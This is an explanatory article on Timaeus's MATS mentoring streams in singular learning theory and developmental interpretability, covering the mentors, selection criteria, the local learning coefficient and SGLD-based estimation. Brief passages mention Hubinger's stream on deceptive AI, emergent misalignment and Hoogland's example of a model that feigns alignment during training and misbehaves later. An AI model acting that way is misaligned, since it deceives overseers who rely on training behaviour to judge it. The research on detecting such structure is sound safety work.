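# Timaeus's MATS streams: training researchers in singular learning theory and developmental interpretability

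## Who ran the streams, whom they chose and how they mentored

MATS (ML Alignment & Theory Scholars) is a research fellowship for people entering AI safety, the field that tries to keep advanced AI systems from doing serious harm. Participants, whom MATS used to call scholars and now calls fellows, spend ten to twelve weeks on a full-time research project under an established researcher, mostly in Berkeley or London. MATS says they can then apply for a funded extension of six to twelve months. The programme is divided into streams, each led by a mentor or team of mentors who set the research agenda and choose their own scholars.

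Timaeus, a small nonprofit, ran one of these streams to bring newcomers into two closely related subjects. The mentors were Jesse Hoogland, its executive director, and Daniel Murfet, its research director. Singular learning theory (SLT), founded by the Japanese mathematician Sumio Watanabe, is a mathematical account of how neural networks learn. Developmental interpretability studies a network's internal structure by examining how it forms during training. The public record of the streams is fairly good on what the two mentors wanted from applicants but poor on what their scholars did afterwards.

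### What scholars came to learn

A neural network is a function with a very large number of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training changes them a little at a time to lower the loss, which measures the network's error on its training data. The loss landscape is a map in which each point is a possible combination of parameter values and the height of the ground is the loss there, so training moves the network downhill.

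A valley on a map usually has a lowest point, but the low ground in a network's loss landscape spreads out, because many different parameter settings compute the same function. For example, a network with only two parameters might multiply its input first by *a* and then by *b*, so that only their product matters. If the correct product is 6, then 2 and 3 will work, and so will 1 and 6, or −4 and −1.5. These perfect settings form a curve. If the correct product is 0, the perfect settings are two straight lines, *a* = 0 and *b* = 0, which cross at a singularity where both parameters are zero. Changing either parameter on its own there has no effect on what the network computes. In *Embryology of AI*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, Hoogland and Murfet describe the landscapes of real networks as jagged surfaces full of such places, where a model can change internally with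 no outward sign.

The technical definition uses the Fisher information, which measures how sharply a model's predictions change in each parameter direction. A model is singular if, at some parameter settings, that sharpness is zero in some direction. Most machine learning models are singular by this definition, as Lau, Furman and colleagues point out in *The Local Learning Coefficient* (2023). The two-parameter network is singular at every setting, because you can always raise one parameter slightly and lower the other to compensate.

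Textbook statistics assumes that a model has one best setting and that moving away from it in any direction changes the predictions. More data then narrows the range of plausible settings around that one. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2025), summarising Watanabe's work, explains that singular models can behave differently. Accuracy competes with complexity, and at some point the learner can abruptly switch from one region of settings to another, so that learning happens in stages. Watanabe's theorems concern Bayesian learning, in which the learner keeps a probability for every possible setting and revises them all as data come in. Engineers instead train networks by repeatedly adjusting a single setting to reduce error, and Lee and colleagues name the link between the two processes as the main theoretical gap in their framework.

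Interpretability research tries to work out what a neural network computes, usually after training has finished. Developmental interpretability studies the stages a network goes through during training, borrowing from biology the idea that you can learn a lot about an organism by watching it grow. When Timaeus launched, it described the key idea in terms of phase transitions, which are abrupt reorganisations during training. If researchers could detect and understand these, they might be able to stop dangerous capabilities or values from forming. By February 2024 Timaeus had begun to speak of "developmental stages", because the changes its researchers found in small language models were not necessarily fast when counted in training steps.

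SLT provides the measurements used in developmental interpretability, chiefly the local learning coefficient, which measures the effective complexity of a trained solution. Timaeus has noted that researchers can also study development without SLT, or apply SLT to a finished model without studying how it developed.

### A scholar becomes a mentor

Hoogland came to this work through MATS, which he has called "the inflection point" that made him a technical safety researcher. He had a master's degree in theoretical physics from Amsterdam and had co-founded a health-tech startup before he joined the Winter 2022–23 cohort, which had 58 scholars and 17 mentors. According to MATS's alumnus profile, *Jesse Hoogland*, he took part in MATS 3.0 and 3.1 in a stream on deceptive AI under the safety researcher Evan Hubinger. There he became interested in how AI systems develop during training. He later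 helped organise a conference on SLT and alignment in Berkeley in the summer of 2023 and another on developmental interpretability in Oxford that November.

Planning for Timaeus began in June 2023, and it launched in late October. Murfet, a mathematician at the University of Melbourne who worked on algebraic geometry and logic, became research director while keeping his university post. Hubinger, a MATS mentor, advised the new organisation and helped fund it as one of the leads on its first grant, of $142,000. A scholar he had mentored soon ran a MATS stream through Timaeus.

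Timaeus planned to train people from the start. It described its primary focus as "research and research-training", saying that AI safety was short of senior researchers and mentors, and it was mentoring within about three months. MATS lists Hoogland as one of 16 new mentors in its Winter 2024 cohort, which had 20 mentors and 63 scholars in total. Murfet was also new to the programme that winter. Timaeus then had six people, including research assistants, and described its own bottleneck as a lack of people who could lead projects, so the stream was a sizeable commitment.

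Murfet left academia in early 2025 to direct research at Timaeus, which had by then grown to eight people and had about $2.5 million for the year. Timaeus still worked remotely but told job applicants to expect a base in Berkeley or London within six months. By July 2025 MATS had listed both men as confirmed mentors for Winter 2026. It is unclear whether they took scholars in the cohorts between those two winters. MATS's *Summer 2025* gives totals of 98 fellows and 57 mentors but names no streams.

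### Two descriptions, about two years apart

Both surviving MATS descriptions of the stream are undated, but each can be dated roughly. In the earlier one, *Developmental Interpretability*, the mentors refer applicants to the closing talk of a 2023 lecture series on SLT and alignment and describe Timaeus as already operating, so the text dates from the second half of 2023 at the earliest. Its most likely readers were applicants for Winter 2024, although MATS may have reused it later.

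The later one, MATS's *Dan Murfet, Jesse Hoogland*, must date from 2025, because Murfet writes in it that he has left academia, and it was online by December of that year. That date fits the Winter 2026 cohort, for which MATS had already confirmed Murfet and Hoogland.

In the earlier version the mentoring was entirely remote, over the developmental interpretability server on Discord, a chat platform. Scholars would meet Murfet weekly in a group, and would meet more often with their project partners and, one-to-one, with Hoogland. The mentors listed algebraic geometry, catastrophe theory, condensed-matter physics, programming language theory and developmental biology as suitable backgrounds, but they required none of these and were giving priority to people with a software background. They wanted applicants who knew PyTorch, the standard library for building neural networks, and who could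 get experiments running quickly on their own. Applicants showed this by spending about ten hours on a small open problem and writing up how far they got.

Two years later, Hoogland and Murfet promised a weekly team meeting with both of them, and a one-to-one with at least one of them every other week. Most scholars would join a team with two to four other people, led by one of the mentors, who would suggest several projects to choose from. They would still use Discord between meetings. Both mentors were now in the San Francisco Bay Area, where most MATS scholars work. On paper, scholars got more time with Murfet and fewer scheduled one-to-ones with Hoogland. MATS tells fellows to expect an hour a week with a mentor. A one-to-one every other week is less than that, but the weekly team meeting would make up the difference.

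The criteria had changed more than the timetable, and the mentors now described two kinds of applicant. Applicants for empirical work needed machine-learning engineering skills at least at the level of ARENA, a training course for safety engineers, and some research experience, possibly in another field. Applicants for theory needed research experience in mathematics, theoretical physics or theoretical computer science. By default, the mentors would look for evidence of research ability "in the form of publications". They still did not require knowledge of SLT, but said a shallow familiarity would help. They asked anyone who passed the first round to read up on it.

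The likely explanation is that the work had changed. In late 2023 Timaeus had just released its software package and did not know whether anyone could measure SLT's central quantities in realistic networks. Finding out required a lot of fast, competent coding. By 2025 the mentors could offer working tools, and the sample projects had become harder to specify and required more than speed in PyTorch. One was to predict what fraction of harmful code in the training data produces emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on narrow bad examples starts to misbehave more widely. Another was to prove that the sampling methods behind the measurements converge.

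Practical reasons probably also explain part of the change. MATS had grown a good deal, and by 2025 it was warning applicants that they might face a coding screen as well as interviews. Mentors who can count on a separate coding test have less need to stress coding themselves, and a publication list is far quicker to read than a ten-hour project. Even so, a capable programmer with no research record, the person the mentors most wanted in the first description, would have struggled to look like a strong candidate in the second.

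### The missing scholars

No public list of the stream's scholars seems to exist, and no paper can be credited to it with confidence. In a progress update in February 2024, while its first stream was under way, Timaeus named research assistants, Melbourne doctoral students and independent collaborators, but no MATS scholars. Among the papers that MATS credits to its Winter 2024 scholars, the closest in subject is *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability*, which draws on SLT. Its MATS scholar is Cindy Wu, and neither Hoogland nor Murfet is a co-author.

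Several newcomers published with Hoogland in 2025, but their acknowledgements credit programmes other than MATS. Jin Hwa Lee and Matthew Smith, who led the paper on influence dynamics, thank the mentorship programme Pivotal. Philipp Alexander Kreer, who led the experiments for *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (Kreer, Wu and colleagues, 2025), held a Pivotal fellowship. In *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers*, Urdshals and Urdshals (2025) thank Hoogland for supervision throughout and credit the ERA fellowship and the Long Term Future Fund for support.

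These papers are the best available evidence of how Hoogland worked with junior researchers, though they can't count as output of the MATS streams. In both of the Pivotal papers, he conceived and led the project and contributed to the theory, while the newcomers built and ran most of the experiments. Lee developed the toy model, Smith designed the language-model experiments, and Kreer did the retraining and scaling runs and the comparison with a rival method. This division of work matches the mentor-led teams and menu of projects in the later MATS description. The papers also show that MATS was one of at least three fellowships through which people reached him, so the lack of identifiable MATS papers is weak evidence of how much mentoring he did.

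### Resolution

In June 2026 the leaders of Timaeus joined researchers from the alignment team of the UK government's AI Security Institute to found a much larger nonprofit. They launched it as Sequent and soon renamed it Resolution. Geoffrey Irving, the institute's chief scientist, leads the research, and the founding team includes Murfet, Hoogland, Stan van Wingerden and Marco Cozzi from Timaeus. They aim to have the equivalent of 40 to 80 full-time staff within two years, with a large base in Berkeley, and to combine mathematical theory with heavily automated experiments.

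Resolution later announced a $160 million grant from the funder Coefficient Giving, which confirmed it six weeks after their first conversation. Of this, $108 million is a base, and the other $52 million depends on how well hiring goes and how much computing the work needs. The total is more than a thousand times Timaeus's starting grant.

The founders do not intend to spend the grant on training beginners. In the launch post, they wrote that they plan to hire experienced people and "do not currently plan to recruit or develop" anyone still early enough in a research career to need substantial mentorship. They conceded that this might reduce opportunities for such people, which they called unwelcome. As partial remedies, they mentioned postdoc-like positions somewhere in the field, good relations with organisations that focus on training, and possible grants to others. The grant includes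 a small regranting budget, which Resolution plans to use for outside alignment research and shared community infrastructure.

This is a reversal for Hoogland and Murfet, whose earlier organisation had named research training as half of its purpose. In both launch posts the founders complain of too few experienced researchers. In 2023 they planned to train more, but in 2026 they plan to gather the existing ones and multiply their output with AI. Resolution's founders believe superintelligence may arrive within a few years, so training a scholar who needs three years to mature looks hardly worthwhile. Yet in the same post they write that machines still lack judgement about which theorems to prove and which experiments to run, and that humans gain it through "long experience and intensive mentorship", which others will now have to provide.

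It is uncertain whether the MATS stream continued after the change. By June 2026 MATS had reissued the later description almost word for word, with "fellows" in place of "scholars", but without linking it to a cohort. MATS planned for 120 fellows and 100 mentors in Summer 2026 but named only a handful of the groups involved, and it did much the same for the Autumn cohort, which was due to finish on 4 December. Neither Timaeus nor Resolution is among those named, but with so many mentors unnamed, this doesn't show that the stream had ended. *Arthur Conmy*, MATS's description of another interpretability stream, is accompanied by a list for Winter 2027 that gives research tracks and cities but no mentors' names. Winter 2026 is the last cohort for which MATS is known to have confirmed Hoogland and Murfet.

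## The local learning coefficient and the starter projects built on it

Timaeus's reading guide for newcomers, *Learn about SLT*, describes estimating the local learning coefficient (LLC) as the key experimental technique for applying SLT to real networks. Applicants to the early stream also started from LLC estimation, and most of the later tools extend it.

### Complexity as a rate of shrinking

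The local learning coefficient (LLC) describes the loss landscape around a trained network whose parameters sit at a low point. The volume of nearby parameter settings whose loss is within a small tolerance ε of the trained network's loss shrinks as ε does, in proportion to ε^λ, sometimes multiplied by a power of log(1/ε). The exponent λ is the LLC. In *The Local Learning Coefficient*, Lau, Furman and colleagues also describe λ as roughly the number of extra bits needed to specify the parameters each time the tolerated error is halved. If λ is low, many nearby settings do almost as well, so the solution needs little precision and counts as simple.

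You can work out λ by hand in small cases. With two parameters and a loss of *u*² + *v*², the settings whose loss is within ε of the minimum form a disc of radius √ε. Its area is πε, so λ = 1. If the loss is (*u* + *v*)², only the sum matters, and these settings form a long strip whose width is proportional to √ε, so λ = 1/2. With one parameter and a loss of *u*⁴, the settings run from −ε^(1/4) to ε^(1/4), so λ = 1/4. If you cut ε by a factor of 10,000, the disc's area shrinks 10,000-fold, the strip's width 100-fold and the interval's length tenfold.

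In an ordinary bowl-shaped valley, each parameter adds 1/2 to the LLC, so a textbook model with *d* parameters has an LLC of *d*/2. A direction that doesn't affect the loss, as with the strip, adds nothing. In the *u*⁴ case, the parameter does affect the loss, but the valley floor is so flat that it adds only 1/4. Its curvature at the bottom is zero, so a method that counted only curved directions would miss it.

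The logarithmic factor appears at some singularities. When the correct product is 0 in the network that multiplies its input by *a* and then by *b*, the loss is proportional to *a*²*b*² and the good settings form a cross along the two axes. The area of the cross shrinks like √ε × log(1/ε). The LLC at the crossing is therefore 1/2, the same as when the correct product is 6, but the logarithmic factor makes the area shrink slightly more slowly.

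### Estimating it by sampling

Nobody can measure such a volume directly in a space with millions of dimensions. The standard estimator instead wanders around the trained parameters, which Lau and colleagues call *w*\*, and records how much worse the loss gets:

1. Start at *w*\* and record the loss there.
2. Pick a small random batch of training data and move the parameters slightly downhill on it, as in training. At the same time, pull them back towards *w*\* with strength γ.
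3. Add a little random noise to every parameter, so that the sampler keeps moving, and record the loss.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times, discard the early samples and average the loss over the rest.

Steps 2 and 3 are stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD). The estimate is then

λ̂ = *n*β × (average sampled loss − loss at *w*\*),

where *n* is the number of training examples and β, the inverse temperature, is usually 1/log *n*, using the natural logarithm.

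The formula works because an ideal sampler visits each setting with probability proportional to e^(−*n*βε), where ε is the setting's excess loss. If the volume of settings with excess loss below ε grows like ε^λ, the average excess loss is λ/(*n*β), and multiplying by *n*β gives λ. For example, if a network is trained on 10,000 examples and the sampled loss averages 0.02 above the starting loss, *n*β is 10,000/log 10,000, or about 1,086, and the LLC is about 21.7. The network is then about as complex as a textbook model with 43 parameters, however many parameters it has itself.

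| Setting | What it controls | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Step size | How far the sampler moves each time | Too small, and it explores too little, giving a low LLC. Too large, and it becomes unstable, giving a high LLC or numerical overflow. |
| γ | How strongly the sampler returns to *w*\* | Too weak, and it may wander into a deeper valley. Too strong, and the pull drowns out the shape of the landscape. |
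| β | How strongly the sampler favours low loss | A lower value lets it climb further up the valley sides, where the shape may differ. |
| Chains | The number of separate runs from *w*\* | With only one, you can't see how much the estimate varies by chance. |
| Draws | The number of samples recorded in each chain | Too few, and the run may end before the loss levels off, giving a low LLC. |

The recorded loss should rise at first and then flatten out. If it is still rising towards the end, even slowly, the LLC can be seriously underestimated. A negative LLC is also a bad sign. It means the sampler found lower loss than it started with, either because *w*\* was not near a minimum or because the sampler drifted away. Lau and colleagues suggest keeping γ between 1 and 10, lowering the step size and running longer chains.

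They also recommend calculating how often an older sampling method would have accepted SGLD's moves, and they aim for a rate of 90–95%. A lower rate means too much numerical error, so the step size should be reduced. The advice in their appendix is to raise it, which contradicts the appendix's own account of what large steps do. A beginner who followed that advice would make a failing run worse.

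Timaeus packaged all of this in a Python library called devinterp. Van Wingerden, Hoogland and colleagues (2024) warned in *DevInterp*, the page for version 1.2, that LLC estimation was "more of an art than a science" and would take "some time and pain". Snell, Wind and colleagues (2026) give an example in *DevInterp*, for version 2.0, with four chains of 200 draws and *n*β set directly to 30. The sampler would range much higher up the valley sides than with the 1,086 in the calculation above. You can't safely compare LLCs from two experiments unless they used the same settings.

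### Checking it against known answers

For most networks nobody knows the true LLC, so estimates can't be checked against it. Deep linear networks are an exception, because in 2024 the mathematician Miki Aoyagi published an exact formula for their learning coefficients. Each layer in these networks only multiplies by a matrix, so a stack of layers can't compute anything that a single layer couldn't, but the loss landscape is still complicated.

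Furman and Lau (2024), in *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale*, generated random deep linear networks with up to 100 million parameters and found that the estimates closely matched the formula. On a small nonlinear network, they also compared SGLD with a slower sampler that uses all the data at every step, and the two agreed almost exactly. This check was important because sampling with small batches has no mathematical guarantee of unbiased results.

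The success depended on tuning. For networks of about 100 million parameters, Lau and colleagues took five times as many steps as for networks of about a thousand parameters, and made each step 25 times smaller. They kept only the last tenth of each run, and some runs still diverged.

The comparison was also inexact, because Aoyagi's formula gives the lowest LLC among all the best solutions, while the experiments measured the LLC at one solution picked at random. Furman and Lau expected the two to be close but couldn't be certain. In *From Global to Local*, Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025) later built a benchmark that includes exact local values for typical solutions, though only in networks of up to about 10,000 parameters, because the calculation is infeasible for larger ones. They found that samplers that adapt the step size to each parameter estimate the LLC better than plain SGLD.

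Outside linear networks, researchers mostly compare LLCs with one another. When Lau and colleagues trained an image classifier, higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum all gave a lower LLC and better accuracy on new images. The training loss had usually fallen to zero, so it could not be used to distinguish these networks. These results are good evidence that the estimate measures something real, but they don't show whether its values are correct.

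### Ten hours on an open problem

The early stream's ten-hour selection task was a small experiment of this kind. For fairness, MATS told applicants to stay under sixteen hours. The mentors did not expect them to solve their chosen problem, or even "to make much progress at all", and required no previous knowledge of developmental interpretability. Applicants could propose their own question or copy wholesale from the devinterp example notebooks, which mix explanation with runnable code. They could also reuse a relevant application to the stream run by Neel Nanda, another interpretability researcher.

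The mentors pointed applicants to a list of project ideas on the developmental interpretability website and an open-problems channel on Discord. By February 2024 Timaeus was also publicising lists of open problems and learning materials. Version 1.2 of devinterp had notebooks on diagnosing failed runs, choosing settings and studying grokking, in which a network memorises its training data and only much later learns the general rule. Its page warned users not to expect the code to work on the first attempt, so it made sense for applicants to pick a very small question.

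LessWrong's *Singular Learning Theory* index lists some work from late 2023 that is about the right size for a starter project. At a hackathon, one group investigated the learning coefficient of networks that do modular addition (addition that wraps around, like the hours on a clock). Another project estimated the effective dimension of networks that read handwritten digits.

Zach Furman's pen-and-paper exercises followed in August 2024, too late for the first stream's applicants. An early exercise starts with a bell curve whose centre is an adjustable parameter μ, then changes the centre to μ³. The model can still produce the same curves, but its learning coefficient falls from 1/2 to 1/6 when the true centre is zero. Later exercises cover two-layer linear networks and the sampling formula.

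In the later description, MATS sends applicants who pass the first round to *Learn about SLT*, which starts everyone on an introduction written as a dialogue. Applied learners then read the papers on LLC estimation, try the notebooks, read summaries of the developmental interpretability papers and start measuring their own models. Theoretical learners read Liam Carroll's series *Distilling Singular Learning Theory* and then do Furman's exercises, with the warning that "reading is not enough". They then read a survey by Watanabe and his two textbooks, the grey one from 2009, which is difficult and contains the main proofs, and the green one from 2018, which focuses more on how singular models learn. The applied route is much shorter and doesn't require learning algebraic geometry before running an experiment.

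### Watching a toy model learn

A good first project is to track the LLC while a very small network trains. One such network is the toy model of superposition, which researchers at Anthropic introduced in 2022 to study how a network stores more features than it has dimensions. In one version, the input is a list of six numbers, only one of which is non-zero. The network compresses the list into two numbers and is trained to reconstruct all six from them. It has only 18 parameters (12 weights and 6 biases). The weights give each input an arrow in a plane, so you can draw what the network has learned.

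In *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (2023), Chen, Lau and colleagues proved that the loss levels off where the arrows form certain regular polygons, and calculated exact LLCs for some of them. The hexagon has a loss of 0.048 and an LLC of 8.5. Rotating the figure doesn't change the loss, so only 17 of the 18 parameters matter, and each adds 1/2 to the LLC. In the pentagon, the sixth arrow and its bias are free to vary, so three fewer parameters matter and the LLC is only 7, but the loss is higher, at 0.069.

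To repeat their main experiment, you would train the network on 1,000 examples, starting close to a square, where the loss is high. You would save the parameters at regular intervals, estimate the LLC at each point with 500 SGLD steps, and plot it beside the loss and the arrows. Chen and colleagues found that the loss stays flat for a while, then drops suddenly as the arrows rearrange, and that the LLC jumps up with each drop. They call this pattern "opposing staircases". Some estimates at the flattest points were negative, though still in the right order. A beginner could try to fix those by tuning the sampler. Version 2.0 of devinterp assumes a language model, so this project needs an older version or a custom function to calculate the loss.

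The same paper quantified the tradeoff between accuracy and complexity in Bayesian learning. A Bayesian learner with *n* examples prefers the region with the lowest free energy, which is roughly *n* × loss + λ log *n*, so accuracy counts for more as *n* grows. The theory predicted that the learner would switch from the pentagon to the hexagon at about 600 examples, and sampling showed the switch between 600 and 700.

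But Chen and colleagues never saw that switch happen in ordinary training. They proposed that every sudden change in training has a Bayesian counterpart, but allowed that some Bayesian changes may never happen in training. Their analysis supported this for most of the changes they saw and was inconclusive for two. The toy model is valuable for a beginner because the theory gives exact predictions about it, including one that doesn't match what happens in training.

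### Sorting lists

*Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* applies the same method to a network closer to a language model. Urdshals and Urdshals trained a transformer with one layer and two attention heads, the parts that carry information from earlier items to later ones. The transformer learned to sort lists of ten different numbers between 0 and 50. They used consumer graphics cards, so a student could afford to do something similar.

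In the first hundred or so steps the network learned to sort, its loss fell and its LLC climbed quickly. Both then levelled off while the two heads handled overlapping ranges of numbers. In the third stage the heads divided the numbers between them, the loss fell a little further and the LLC fell too. This happened even without weight decay, a common technique that penalises large weights and might have explained the simplification.

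The LLC fell here, whereas in the toy model it rose in steps. Chen and colleagues expect complexity to rise in a Bayesian transition, because more data makes extra accuracy outweigh the added complexity. This network became both more accurate and simpler, so no trade-off delayed the change. Ordinary training probably just took time to reach the better arrangement.

The training data affected which arrangement appeared. In the original lists, neighbouring numbers in the sorted order were about 4.7 apart on average. When Urdshals and Urdshals cut the average gap to about 2.2, one head eventually stopped copying numbers and began to suppress the other head's copying. This made the sorting network more confident, whereas similar heads that earlier researchers had found in the language model GPT-2 made that model less confident. After varying the data in many ways, Urdshals and Urdshals concluded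 that the size and spread of the gaps were among the main influences on how the heads specialised. They could vary one property of the data at a time, which is much harder with ordinary text.

### Larger projects in the later stream

By 2025 the stream offered scholars three more tools. The refined LLC measures the complexity of one part of a network, or its complexity on one kind of data. In episode 38.2 of the AXRP podcast, Hoogland described using it to find a new circuit in language models (Filan, 2024). Susceptibilities measure how strongly a chosen part of the network responds to a small change in the mix of data. Bayesian influence functions estimate how individual training examples affect the model's predictions, by checking which losses rise and fall together as the sampler moves. All three use the same kind of sampling as the LLC, so they have the same tuning problems.

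One suggested project was to use Bayesian influence functions to study or improve unlearning, the removal of particular knowledge from a trained model. The functions might identify the training examples that most support the unwanted knowledge, and show whether unlearning had removed that knowledge or only hidden it.

A scholar predicting how much harmful code it takes to produce emergent misalignment could model this as a competition between two solutions whose balance changes as the harmful share grows. Chen and colleagues mention transitions caused by changing the data distribution but leave them aside, so the toy model is only a starting point. The project has the advantage of a clear test, since the scholar predicts the fraction first and then trains the models.

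The projects suggested to theorists include proving that samplers like SGLD, given enough steps, draw from the distribution the formula assumes. So far, the main evidence for SGLD is that it gives the right answers in networks where the answers are known. If a proof covered realistic networks, researchers would know when to trust SGLD in networks where the answers are unknown.

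## Timaeus's case for interpretability grounded in theory

Timaeus wants interpretability to start from a theory of how a network's internal parts came to be there. In its strongest form, the argument has four steps:

1. Training data determines how a model behaves, by shaping the loss landscape that training moves through.
2. Structure forms inside the model in stages, and researchers can detect these from the geometry of the landscape even when the loss hides them.
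3. The measurements work on large models.
4. A theory of the link between data and structure would therefore let researchers read what a model has learned, and later steer it by changing its data.

### Steam engines before thermodynamics

In the talk *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety*, Hoogland (2025) compared AI developers to the engineers who built steam engines before anyone understood heat. By the early 1800s, tinkering had made the engines steadily more efficient, and they ran at increasingly high pressures and temperatures. In 1817 a steamboat's boiler exploded at Norwich, killing ten people. A House of Commons committee then recommended wrought iron instead of cast iron, safety valves and pressure tests. By Hoogland's account, the committee also asked for research into the laws behind the engines' performance, and thermodynamics followed decades later.

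Hoogland compares guardrails to safety valves, tests for dangerous capabilities to pressure tests, and scaling laws to the early gas laws. Scaling laws predict that bigger models with more data will do better overall, but they are much less reliable for predicting any particular ability.

The comparison is a better argument for theory's long-term importance than for its urgency, because in Hoogland's account the practical measures came first and did not require thermodynamics. He thinks the equivalent measures for AI will eventually fall short as systems grow more powerful.

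### From data to behaviour

For the first step, Hoogland points out that alignment techniques are mostly ordinary training methods with different data. Training a model to predict the next word of web text gives it general capabilities, and training it the same way on examples of good behaviour is safety fine-tuning. He adds that training one architecture on different datasets produces completely different models, while different architectures trained on the same data often learn similar internal representations.

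However, a low loss doesn't show what a model has learned. Two models can reach the same loss through different internal mechanisms, and models that behave identically in training can behave differently once people use them. Hoogland's example is a model that pretends to be aligned during training and misbehaves later. If its behaviour doesn't reveal the pretence, researchers have to examine its structure.

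The landscape can help because internal structure affects its shape. For example, if a neuron never activates, its output is always zero, so multiplying that output by any number doesn't change what the network computes. This creates a flat direction in the landscape and lowers the LLC. Timaeus is betting that more interesting structures also affect the landscape. In its review of 2024, Timaeus wrote that data and architecture determine the landscape, the landscape and the optimiser determine the course of training, and training determines which algorithms the model learns.

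### Why a learner changes its mind

The theory's central formula is the free energy, *n* × loss + λ log *n*, which Chen and colleagues used for the toy model. The region with the lowest free energy is favored. Hoogland likens this quantity to free energy in physics, which combines energy with entropy because energy alone could not account for heat.

Suppose a complex solution's loss is 0.01 lower than a simple one's, and its λ is 50 higher. Its accuracy lowers its free energy by 0.01 × *n* relative to the simple solution, and its complexity raises it by 50 × log *n*.

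| Training examples | Saving from lower loss | Cost of complexity | Favoured solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | 345 | Simple |
| 54,500 | 545 | 545 | Neither |
| 100,000 | 1,000 | 576 | Complex |

With more examples, the complex solution's advantage in fit grows much faster than its complexity penalty, so it eventually becomes more probable. The switch is abrupt because the odds depend exponentially on the difference in free energy. At 54,000 examples the odds favour the simple solution by more than 100 to 1, and at 55,000 they favour the complex one by about 70 to 1.

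Changing the mix of data can move the switch. If a new mix halves the difference in loss, the switch comes at about 117,000 examples. If it removes the difference, the switch from the simple solution never happens.

The formula omits some smaller terms, and Hoogland accepts that Bayesian learning differs from ordinary training. He derives predictions from the Bayesian theory and checks them in networks trained the usual way.

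### Generalising first, memorising later

In *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) applied the formula to a puzzle other researchers had already noticed. They trained transformers with 2.65 million parameters on sequences of 16 worked examples. Each sequence followed a hidden rule, a set of eight numbers used to compute outputs from inputs, and the model had to infer the rule from the examples so far. They drew the rules from a fixed set, whose size they varied from 1 to 32,768.

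A model can solve this problem by memorising the set of rules and working out which one is in use, or by using ridge regression, a standard statistical method that works for any rule, including new ones. Memorising is always at least slightly more accurate on the rules in the set, but it should become more complex as the set grows. A model should therefore go straight to memorising if there are few rules and settle on the general method if there are very many. If the number is in between, it should learn the general method first and later abandon it for memorising.

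The models roughly followed this pattern. With up to 128 rules they ended up memorising, and with 362 or more they ended up close to ridge regression. With between 16 and 128 rules, performance on unfamiliar rules improved and then got worse again. The LLC of the memorising models rose with the number of rules, and it passed that of the general solution at about the number where this temporary improvement first appeared. The temporary improvement was already known, so the LLC measurements are the more valuable evidence.

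Some of the results don't fit the theory. The LLC of the memorising models unexpectedly stopped rising once there were more than 32 rules. The formula also implies that models should always switch from the general solution to memorising eventually, but models trained on large sets of rules never did. Carroll and colleagues suggest several possible reasons, including limited capacity, too little training and a real difference between Bayesian and ordinary learning, but could not decide among them. They used the formula only for the general pattern and did not calculate when a model would switch.

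### Finding stages from the landscape

In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) used the LLC to look for stages in two models. One was a 3-million-parameter language model trained on ordinary text. The other had about 50,000 parameters and learned a regression task like Carroll's, but with a new rule for every sequence. They estimated the LLC throughout training, marked a boundary wherever its curve levelled off, and looked for changes in each model between the boundaries. In the table, a token is a word or part of a word.

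| Model | Training steps | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 0–900 | It learned which token tends to follow the current one. |
| Language | 900–6,500 | It learned common phrases and began to use the position of tokens. |
| Language | 6,500–8,500 | Some first-layer attention heads began to focus on the previous token. The LLC fell. |
| Language | 8,500–17,000 | Induction heads formed, and the model began to learn from context. |
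| Language | After 17,000 | No significant change. |
| Regression | 0–1,000 | It learned the best guess to make without looking at the examples. |
| Regression | 1,000–40,000 | It learned to infer the rule from the examples. |
| Regression | 40,000–320,000 (two stages) | It got worse at unusually large inputs, and many weights near its output went to zero. The LLC fell. |
| Regression | After 320,000 | No significant change. |

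An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts the token that followed it. If a text contains "the cat", the head will predict "cat" after the next "the".

The regression model is the best example of a change that doesn't show up in the loss. Between steps 40,000 and 320,000, it kept improving on typical sequences while becoming more fragile.

Eight of the ten stages coincided with a significant change, and similar divisions appeared when Hoogland and colleagues repeated the training from other random starting points. This is good evidence that the stage boundaries are meaningful, at least in small models, but it doesn't show that the landscape causes the changes, a question the team left to future work. The title no longer included "Drives" when a journal published the paper in 2025 as *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers*.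 The falls in the LLC, like the one in the sorting network, also need explaining.

These slow changes led Timaeus to speak of stages instead of phase transitions. Timaeus also said it did not expect all structure to form this way, only enough to make developmental interpretability worthwhile.

### Telling attention heads apart

The LLC of a whole model can show that something has changed but not where. In *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024) therefore measured the LLC of each of the 16 attention heads in the same language model separately, varying only that head's weights during sampling and holding the rest of the network fixed.

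The heads' curves looked alike early in training but later diverged. When an automatic clustering method sorted the curves by shape, the groups matched the heads' functions. Induction heads fell into one group, for example, and heads that memorise common phrases into another. In the second layer, heads that had memorised more phrases tended to have a higher LLC, while heads that followed a simple procedure had a lower one. This is what you would expect if the LLC measures how much information a head holds.

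The two induction heads finished training with almost the same LLC on ordinary text, but one had a much higher LLC on computer code. Wang and colleagues disabled each head in turn and found that this one mattered more for repeated patterns involving punctuation and special characters. The measurements also led them to a new circuit, in which first-layer heads stop storing some simple phrases and begin to help second-layer heads with harder patterns such as nested brackets. They confirmed this by disabling heads and tracing what passed between them.

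These results are the strongest support for the claim that researchers can use geometry to interpret a model. In both cases, researchers could use other methods to check what they inferred from the LLC. Wang and colleagues could not guarantee that the LLC values were accurate, but they had reason to think the values ranked the heads correctly. They also needed the curves from all of training, because they could not have separated the groups as confidently from the final values alone.

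### Larger models

A method that works only on tiny networks would be of little use for safety. In its review of 2024, Timaeus reported that it had extended its techniques to models with billions of parameters. Its rule of thumb was that anyone who can train a model can also sample around its trained parameters. Timaeus had feared that larger models would need an impractical number of samples, but a few hundred from a handful of chains often gave consistent measurements. Adaptive step sizes also made the sampling settings easier to choose.

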